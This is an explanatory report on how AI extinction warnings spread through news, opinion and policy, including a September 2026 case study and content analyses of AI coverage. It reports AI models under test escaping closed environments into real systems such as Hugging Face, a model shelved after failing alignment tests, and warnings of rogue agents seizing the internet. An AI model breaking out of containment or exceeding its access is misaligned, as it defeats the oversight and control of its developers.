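# Alarm about AI extinction risk and climate change: news coverage, public opinion and policy attention

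## The warnings about AI and how news coverage can affect policy

Since 2023, many of the best-known researchers and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. News organisations across the world have reported these warnings, pollsters have asked people whether they share the worry, and lawmakers have begun to write rules for the companies that build the most capable systems. Such warnings could frighten the public and so lead governments to act, but either step could fail. Scientists have warned about climate change for much longer, so the history of those warnings helps in judging how often alarm leads to action.

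An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so "extinction risk" is the narrower term. People who see such a risk in AI mostly worry about losing control of very capable systems or about people misusing them. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI companies are trying to build superintelligent systems, which would be much smarter than people at everything, but that developers can specify a system's goals only approximately. Even a small error, he said, might leave a system that takes the resources people need to survive and uses them for its own goals. He said loss of control could also happen more slowly, if people hand over jobs and then political decisions to AI until they no longer have a meaningful role. Misuse means that people use AI to do harm.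 *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, included AI-made bioweapons in a list of dangers.

### How the warnings became news in 2023

Krueger told the committee that for most of his career, researchers treated the subject as taboo and feared for their jobs if they raised it. AI became a daily news story after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 British headlines on AI for *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* and found five times as many in May 2023 as in January.

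The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, was an early warning that received wide coverage. The institute is a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. Fortune (2023) reported the letter a week later, when it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May it had 27,565. The letter does not contain the word "extinction". The signatories asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", alongside questions about propaganda and the automation of jobs. They also proposed many remedies, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of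 computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), Future of Life Institute staff described the media coverage as "intense" and wrote that the letter could help "channel the political will" for measures that would take longer than six months. They also admitted that someone had maliciously added the names of people who never signed. That spring, when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre could not keep a straight face, according to Krueger's *Facing ai extinction* (2023).

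On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, announced that he had left Google. He wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He told the BBC that his age, 75, had also played a part. Much of what he said to reporters concerned convincing fakes, lost jobs and "bad actors", but he also said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Within days he compared the threat with climate change.

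The Center for AI Safety published the shortest of the warnings, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May. Its single 22-word sentence calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed by that day. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed.

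Hendrycks told Roose that the brevity was deliberate. He said a list of 30 interventions "dilutes the message", and people who disagreed about the exact danger or the right remedy could still agree on one sentence. The pause letter had included such a list, and few people at the leading labs had signed it.

The organisers' aims largely explain why the statement used the word "extinction". Krueger, who initiated it, had watched colleagues avoid that subject for a decade. In the preamble, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that those who take the risks seriously know that others do too. A milder phrase would have worked poorly, because a researcher could sign a sentence about serious harms without admitting to the stigmatised belief that AI could cause extinction.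 Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had shared their fears only in private. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he also argued from precedent, noting that few people thought about pandemics before COVID-19 and that countries had managed to cooperate against nuclear war.

The sentence does not name climate change, though the words "such as" leave the list open and the signatories include the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock. The press release does not explain the omission. The wording groups AI with dangers that can strike suddenly rather than with climate change, which builds up over decades.

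The New York Times, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC all covered the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Mowshowitz (2023) noted with pleasure in *AI #14* that no one laughed when a reporter raised the question again at the White House. The center's newsletter cited another sign of a changed mood in Washington, a new federal research plan that called for work on the existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of tasks). But the White House had released the plan on 23 May, a week before the statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. When interest is already rising, it is easy to credit a warning with changes it did not cause.

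Some people thought the warnings did harm. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why companies keep releasing a technology that frightens them. She quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and biased systems. The claim that talk of extinction draws concern away from the harms AI does now is called the distraction hypothesis. Both nonprofits denied that people must choose between the two concerns. The Future of Life Institute wrote that they are not "mutually exclusive", and the Center for AI Safety's press release included a call to address present harms. Neither claim is evidence of how audiences react, which researchers can measure. In CJR's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023), Mecklin, the *Bulletin*'s editor, thought the warnings would be useful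 if they led governments to take the downsides seriously and start managing the technology.

### From a headline to a law

Mecklin's "if" covers several steps, most of which have names in research on news and politics. The first is salience, which is how important an issue seems to someone compared with other issues. A person can believe that AI is very dangerous and still rank it far below the cost of living. Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people and politicians think are important. In the classic study, published in 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They compared the issues the voters named as important with the issues that got the most coverage in the news available to those voters, and the two rankings matched almost perfectly.

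That match is a correlation from a single campaign. Editors might have been following their readers, or both might have been reacting to the same events. Roe and Perkins assume in their study of headlines that coverage influences readers. Later experiments by other researchers supported this, but it needs to be checked for each issue. An obvious alternative explanation for any rise in concern about AI is that hundreds of millions of people have used the products themselves.

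When an issue is salient, politicians still have to decide what to do about it. Framing, the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, affects how people judge it and so which remedy seems fitting. If people see AI as similar to nuclear weapons, an international inspectorate seems natural. Roose reported that OpenAI's leaders had proposed one, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a week before the statement. If people see the problem as biased software, audits and lawsuits seem more useful. If they see AI as a race with China, the remedy may be to develop it faster.

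A reporter can also frame a story by choosing which remarks to quote. DW quoted Hinton as saying that scientists should not expand AI further until they understood whether they could control it. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said "I don't think we should stop developing this stuff", because he expected more benefits than risks in the shorter term and thought China would gain a big lead if the United States stopped. The two remarks may be compatible, but someone who read only the DW report could form a different idea of what Hinton wanted from someone who read only the BBC's.

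News coverage can influence politicians in at least two ways. It may change what voters think, though politicians will respond to that only if enough voters care about the issue when they choose a candidate. Politicians may also respond directly to the news, because a journalist has asked them a question or because they take headlines as a sign of what voters will soon want. Sunak's reply looks like a direct response, since it came too quickly for public opinion to have shifted first. Politicians also hear from AI companies directly. In the weeks before the May statement, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had met President Biden and Vice President Harris, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had testified to the Senate. A law that follows many headlines may result more from such meetings than from the headlines. Politicians also influence the news, because hearings and summits, like the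 one Britain hosted that November, attract coverage.

Governments can give an issue time and effort, known as policy attention, without passing legislation on it. The political scientist John Kingdon studied this gap in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), for which he interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem; specialists refine their favoured proposals for years, often with no particular problem in mind; and elections or shifts in national mood change what is politically possible. A major change becomes likely when all three briefly come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window. On this account, an alarming headline can help establish a problem, but it achieves little if no workable proposal is ready or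 if the people in power are hostile. The one-sentence statement named a problem without proposing a remedy, which won signatures but left others to decide what the remedy would be.

Policy windows often open after a focusing event, a sudden and widely noticed event that pushes an issue onto the agenda. Thomas Birkland, who studied disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills in *After Disaster* (1997), added that such an event does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. An open letter fits this definition poorly because it is only a statement. People who work on AI risk talk instead of "warning shots", which *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes as events that could persuade people who are waiting for more evidence, often by causing harm short of catastrophe. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*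 argues against the hope that such a disaster would bring easy support for safety policy. Kingdon's account supports this criticism, since an accident can draw attention to a problem but does not provide a policy proposal or the votes to pass it.

Public attention also fades. The economist Anthony Downs described how in a 1972 essay on environmental concern, "Up and Down with Ecology". His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

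1. In the pre-problem stage, the bad condition exists and experts are worried, but the public has not noticed.
2. In the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, often after dramatic events, the public notices and feels confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People then realise what real progress would cost, in money and in benefits that they or others would have to give up.
4. Interest gradually declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened by the remedies or get bored, while some other issue enters its own second stage.
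5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from brief revivals, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the enthusiasm may keep working.

Downs's essay had no systematic data, so it is a hypothesis that the cycle applies to any given issue. He thought the cycle was most likely for problems that hurt only a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and lack lasting drama. AI extinction risk fits this description only in part. Many people benefit from AI, but nobody has yet suffered the harm, so the drama has to come from predictions. The fifth stage matters most for policy because a short period of alarm can have lasting effects if it leads to a new institution before people lose interest.

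### Which evidence can test which link

A case report on one burst of coverage, such as the one in September 2026, can establish who gave the warning, which outlets carried it and what officials did next, but not what would have happened without the coverage or whether that month was typical. Content analysis, in which researchers sort a large sample of articles by subject or tone, can help them judge whether it was typical. They can also use it to test the first step by which coverage might affect policy, because news that rarely mentions extinction can do little to bring it to the public's attention. To study framing, researchers can compare headlines with technical papers and see how far the press changes the risk narrative, which is the account of what is dangerous about a technology, who is threatened and how soon.

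Surveys come next because they measure what people believe and how they rank it. The answers depend heavily on whether the question is prompted, naming the danger for respondents to rate, or unprompted, so that they must think of it themselves. Surveys can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of using a chatbot at work. Experiments can, because researchers randomly assign who reads the alarming message. They can also test the distraction hypothesis. But most experiments measure attitudes soon after a single message, and lawmaking takes years.

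The record on climate change is long enough to show whether attention comes back after it fades and whether laws follow, while the record on AI is still too short. The comparison is limited because climate scientists can point to measured warming and present damage, and people who warn of AI extinction have no comparable evidence. The record of AI hearings, bills and laws bears most directly on Mecklin's "if", but rival explanations are also hardest to exclude there, because companies lobby and governments change in the same months that the headlines appear.

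## A case report: the warnings of September 2026

By September 2026 the public had already heard about AI systems getting out of their developers' control. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models under test had escaped their closed environments and entered real computer systems without permission, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). An OpenAI model got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). On 8 September, a 27-year-old researcher resigned from Anthropic.

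### What Coxon and Hubinger said

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a very large amount of text. He announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly", and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. In the third post he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability, and his claim was about what other people believe. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but he heard them express fear in private.

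Much of the thread concerned why people with such beliefs keep building AI. He thought many at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they expected nobody else to act responsibly and so thought they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take on its own. He was still optimistic about coordination, because incidents like the one at Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more likely. Preventing a global race was harder and might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by asking lab researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

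Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied that "Jacob is correct" and that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was greater than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates his reply to the following day. Timestamps in *The AI Apocalypse?* (Zeteo, 2026), a collection of posts by people in the industry, show that he replied 83 minutes after the original post, so he was not responding to heavy press coverage.

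The two statements are easy to confuse. Coxon wrote about a possibility within roughly four years and attributed the belief to others, while Hubinger gave his own estimate over ten years. Hubinger did not explain in the post how he had reached his figure, and critics soon objected to it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, yet most people who hear "10%" from an alignment lead will take it for an expert estimate. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, used a standard definition of risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, and objected that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard. These are good reasons not to treat the number as a measurement, but "could" without a number leaves readers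 to guess whether the speaker means one chance in ten or one in a million.

Other insiders agreed with Coxon over the next day or so. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, called his view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability he would put on literal extinction, but he saw many ways for AI to go badly and found the pace "frankly terrifying". These people chose to reply, and colleagues who disagreed had little reason to contradict a departing researcher in public. The replies therefore show that several insiders hold the belief, but not how common it is.

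### How the story spread

According to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread went up on X. The next day the Associated Press sent out a wire story, printed in local papers such as Newsday, which said the posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight". But X counts views, and one person can account for several. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views.

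Most of those views went to the opening post, which does not mention extinction. When Zeteo collected the posts, the third, which claimed that AI could kill everyone, had 24.1 million views. Hubinger's reply, which endorsed that claim and gave a figure for the risk, had 40.2 million.

Some editors also put Hubinger's estimate ahead of the resignation. The Associated Press led with the resignation, but the BBC opened its report of 9 September with the estimate, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduced. Tom's Hardware, a trade site, began its headline with *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and put the resignation in the second half.

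Television coverage followed on the evening of 9 September. Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that today's models scared him less than the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". CBS and PBS also interviewed Coxon. On 10 September Fortune republished the wire story as Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), with a headline that wrongly referred to what Coxon saw "in 3 years of working at the lab". The three years covered both companies, and he had spent most of them at OpenAI. By 11 September the story had reached celebrity news. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) presented his warning about what could happen as a prediction of when it could happen.

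The follow-up pieces addressed different questions. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained on 10 September that Coxon had not told people what they were supposed to do. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argued four days later that the message was old and that people were now scared enough to believe it. On 15 September, a week after the thread, NPR broadcast *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), an explainer on whether and how AI could wipe out humanity, which is arguably what a listener would want to know first.

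On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and warning that swarms of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo compared the two men's texts and found that they agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

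### The warnings of October and November

On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The next day Axios covered a dispute over its own reporting in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), which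 said that Amodei had also accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning.

Each report contained news of its own, so it would be misleading to describe them all as one story that Coxon started. Journalists would probably have covered a cancelled flagship model in any year. His thread may have led outlets to give these stories more space, or made employees more willing to talk to reporters, but a list of events isn't enough to establish either effect.

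### Whether doom is a sales pitch

Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing initial public offerings, their first sales of shares to the public. Benthall noted on 10 September that the warnings coincided with these preparations. By 27 October, when Mowshowitz (2026) published *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic had filed its offering document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A warning that the product might be powerful enough to end civilisation could help a company raise a great deal of money from investors, and some critics thought the warnings were intended to do this. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, wrote of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic".

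*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), published in Fortune, made a more careful version of the argument. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real. He argues that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, "intentional or not", because a technology that could wipe out civilisation can surely handle someone's work emails. His argument doesn't depend on whether the people giving the warning are sincere, because it is about how the warning affects sales.

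His own research doesn't fit the claim very well. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. So in their own advertisements, AI companies promise to make life easier. Predictions of doom might still appeal to investors, who stand to profit if the technology becomes powerful.

The science writer Philip Ball criticised the coverage twice. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published in The New World on 14 September, Ball (2026) wrote that he thought Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith, but feared that alarm could still become "a kind of salesmanship". He also cited Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who thinks that talk of existential threats may be a smokescreen for present dangers. This is a form of the distraction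 hypothesis. Ball was hardest on journalists. When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario that ends in extinction, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face incident, and Ball thought the interviewer should have replied, "so that's it?"

Ball's second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect on 7 October, was more critical of the industry. He described extinction as a story that AI companies have imposed on everyone else. He argued that the companies have spent years presenting their founders as geniuses whose work ordinary people can't understand, so reporters assume that the people who make the technology know best.

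In the earlier piece he had given an example of how the industry's language shifts blame. Many reports described OpenAI's model as having "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Her correction is fair, and it puts the responsibility on OpenAI. It is less reassuring about the future, because people who worry about losing control of AI expect developers to make this sort of mistake.

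Critics on the political right focused on Coxon himself. Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, questioned the resignation on the conservative site Townhall on 10 September. According to paddo, the Daily Caller reported that Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July, and sceptics took the timing of the Wall Street Journal exclusive as a sign of coordination. His short stay also drew criticism from outside the right. Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, quoted the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon had reached such a firm conclusion "after six weeks on the job". If the July date is correct, he was there for about ten weeks at most.

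That weakens his authority on how Anthropic works, but it doesn't weaken Hubinger's statement or those of the other employees who backed him. The coordination was evidently real, but people routinely brief a newspaper before an announcement, and doing so is not evidence about whether their claims are true. The political right was not united against him either, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

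The charge that the warnings were marketing fits Coxon badly because he quit. Stanciuc reported that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, and paddo reported that he left before he had earned the right to keep any of his Anthropic shares. The charge is a better fit for the people who stayed. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo's writers wondered whether Thomas would still do so once the share offering had raised billions.

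People outside the companies say much the same thing. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely, and many university researchers signed that year's statement on extinction. So the belief does not depend on having a product to sell. It could still be mistaken, and Ball's complaint that people who build AI have a poor record of predicting its effects applies to Hinton too.

Defenders also point out that warnings invite regulation. Within a day of the thread, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, which a company trying to sell AI would not want. But a company can ask for regulation in general and then press for rules that suit it. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, reviewed a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic. He judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much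 state law.

If the warnings are marketing, people in the labs should sound calmer in private than in public. Coxon claimed that they are more alarmed in private, and internal messages that came out in a lawsuit could show whether he was right. Sales that companies give up are also evidence. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported on 21 October that Amodei had defended Anthropic's record by saying that it held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Lost sales are hard to explain as advertising, though a company can have several reasons for a delay, and Amodei was choosing his own examples.

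Lobbying is probably better evidence than essays or interviews, since a draft bill commits its authors to particular rules. A paragraph on extinction in a share-offering document would probably be weak evidence of what the directors believe, because lawyers list every conceivable danger in these documents to protect the company from lawsuits.

Serazio's version of the accusation needs a different test. An experiment could show whether reading an extinction warning makes investors or customers more willing to pay, and it would not need to establish what the speakers believe.

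### Why this warning spread when earlier ones did not

Coxon said little that was new. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about 1 million, by Lichtenberg's figures. Coxon's first post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that the posts got huge coverage "because these kinds of things always do", but Sharma's much smaller audience counts against that explanation.

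paddo credits the replies. Earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the companies, and this time senior colleagues confirmed the account. Hubinger's reply came early enough to have helped. But Wang posted about 16 hours after Coxon and Thomas about 21, when the thread was already enormous, so its reach may have encouraged insiders to speak as much as the other way round.

Lichtenberg's explanation is political. In February and March 2026, polls on data centres moved from an even split to majority opposition, and by September 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were against building them rapidly. On this account, Coxon had an audience that already resented the industry, and Leike did not. The timing fits, but 77% of people in the same survey were worried about electricity prices, which is a very different concern from extinction, and Lichtenberg has no evidence that the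 people who opposed data centres were the ones who shared the thread. The summer's break-outs fit the timing equally well, since they came after Sharma's resignation and before Coxon's. They also resemble the focusing events that Birkland described.

Luck may also have mattered. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. A cascade can start because of something as trivial as which accounts shared a post first. True claims can set one off as easily as false ones, so 169 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or wrong.

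The timestamps and wire copy make it fairly clear how the story spread. An exclusive and a thread came first, followed by a colleague's number, agency copy, television interviews, commentary and finally an essay from the chief executive. This record cannot show which of the possible causes mattered, because backing from colleagues, anger about data centres and memories of the summer's incidents all coincided that week. Separating them would require comparing many warnings, including those that hardly anyone reported.

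## Content analyses: how much of the news about AI is about extinction

Content analyses, which sort and count large numbers of articles, can show whether news about AI is usually as alarming as it was in September 2026. Several teams have done them, and their results seem to conflict, mostly because they counted different things. In the best available count of extinction coverage, which runs from 2022 to late 2024, about 3% of English-language articles on AI mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

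### How a content analysis works

Researchers choose which outlets, dates and search words to use, and these choices can determine the result. The New York Times was the main source for several of the largest studies of AI news, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). That study excluded the newspaper because it requires a subscription, and instead used 18 of the most visited free sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. Researchers also choose whether to count headlines, whole articles or sentences. Headlines are quick to collect, but editors write them to attract clicks, and the article itself may be calmer.

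The researchers then define their categories and code the texts, ideally with two people working separately on the same sample. The percentage of articles on which the coders agree can be misleading when a category is rare. If each coder labelled 5% of articles "extinction" at random, they would still agree on about 90% of articles, because both would nearly always choose "not extinction". Many researchers therefore report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and about 0 when they guess.

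Hand coding is slow, so recent teams code a few hundred texts themselves, have a language model label the rest, and check its labels against their own. Precision is the share of the model's "extinction" labels that the human coders agree with. Recall is the share of the texts humans labeled "extinction" that the model also labels that way. The F1 score combines the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and reaches 1 only if the model matches the human coders exactly.

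However accurate its coding, a content analysis counts an article once whether ten people or ten million read it, and it doesn't measure whether readers believed it. None of the samples includes the coverage of Coxon's resignation, because most end by 2024 and the most recent ends in June 2026.

### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) come closest to measuring how much AI news is about extinction, because they put existential risk in its own category. They searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that used any of 41 AI-related terms. They kept 163,314 links from national news outlets with a known political leaning, but because of paywalls and dead pages they could collect only 42,853 articles,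 from 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identified 16,312 articles that reported harms or risks from AI, then summarised and categorised each harm.

Of those 16,312 articles, 50.6% covered what the researchers call societal risks, such as job losses and fake election content. Legal and rights problems, such as privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%, existential risk in 7.24%, and environmental damage in 1.86%.

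The 7.24% is a share of only the articles about harm, and comes to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all 42,853 articles on AI. The share mainly about extinction is probably lower, because one mention was enough for an article to count and the category included wars and cyber conflicts that might follow a loss of control. But the 2.8% is an average over 34 months, so it hides peaks such as May 2023.

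The machine coding was mediocre. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.97), but GPT-4o's average F1 against their labels was only 0.60. The researchers dropped the categories in which its recall was below 0.7, but in some of those they kept, precision was only in the low to mid sixties. If existential risk was one of these, with 65% precision and 70% recall, the true number would be 0.65/0.70 of the count, or about 7% lower, because false alarms and misses largely cancel out. Coding errors are therefore unlikely to have turned 10% into 3%.

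If the pages that the team could not collect were similar to those it did collect, the 163,314 links would lead to about 4,500 articles that raised existential risk, or more than 130 a month. Right-leaning outlets raised existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harms and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. It was most common in European and Middle Eastern outlets, at about 9%, and least common in African ones.

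In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos compared six countries in more detail: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They collected 31,252 articles from the same database and period, but this time used the seven risk domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better, with an F1 of 0.90 on 300 harms the researchers had coded by hand.

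Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common domain overall, largely because American outlets supplied almost two-thirds of the articles on harms. The domain ranked first in South Africa (44.6% of articles) and the United States (37.3%). Deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, ranked first in the other four countries, including Israel, where only 25.1% of articles covered social, economic and environmental harms. Despite the domain's broad name, little of this coverage was about the environment, which had only a small share in the 27-country count.

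The MIT scheme has no separate domain for extinction, which falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That domain appeared in 20% of US articles, but it also covers chatbots that make mistakes. Within it, right-leaning US outlets concentrated on catastrophe and loss of control, and left-leaning ones on problems such as ChatGPT's weak guardrails. This is consistent with the gap between left and right in the 27-country figures, but it is hardly independent evidence because the two studies share a team, a database and a period.

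Roe and Perkins classified 37% of their 671 British headlines from early 2023 as "impending danger", a category that includes dangers other than extinction. Their examples include an Independent headline about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation" and a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. They stopped collecting headlines on 30 May 2023, the day the *Statement on AI Risk* came out, so they missed most of the headlines about it.

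For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the Nexis news archive in June 2023 for articles that contained both "existential risk" and AI. She found about 200 in UK newspapers, the first from 2007, and more than 2,000 in all English-language news. Two hundred articles in 16 years is very few, but "existential risk" is an academic phrase. The *Statement on AI Risk* uses "risk of extinction", so the search would miss articles that quoted the statement but didn't use "existential risk". It would also include articles that mention the idea only to dismiss it.

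The broadest sample for 2026 comes from CARMA, a firm that analyses media coverage for companies. It evaluated 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets between January and June. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports that the firm tracked 16 storylines, including "AI as an existential threat". The four most common were about productivity, regulation, trust and international rivalry. AI that operates beyond meaningful human oversight made up 13% of the reasons for distrust in the coverage. It was the leading risk in 2025, but cybercrime and misinformation have since overtaken it.

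*Disappointment or hype* (2026), a content analysis of three prominent US dailies, likewise found more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes another study of three newspapers, in which comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate impacts were a common theme. However, a theme can recur in every newspaper and still appear in only a tiny share of articles. Close readings, such as Horvathova's thesis on UK articles that present AI as an existential risk, can show how such articles work but don't measure how common they are.

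### Whether coverage is more alarmed than approving

Most researchers who measured the tone of AI news before ChatGPT found it favourable. Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 published studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI news from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch, 5,846 articles in all, using software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. These figures don't measure alarm about AI, because a danger label means only that a sentence about AI involves some danger, and AI may be what protects people from it. Later articles also mentioned AI more often, 11.8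 times on average instead of 8.8, which gave each one more chances to receive a danger label. That can't explain the whole rise, because danger labels also grew as a share of all labels, from 1.76% to 2.19%.

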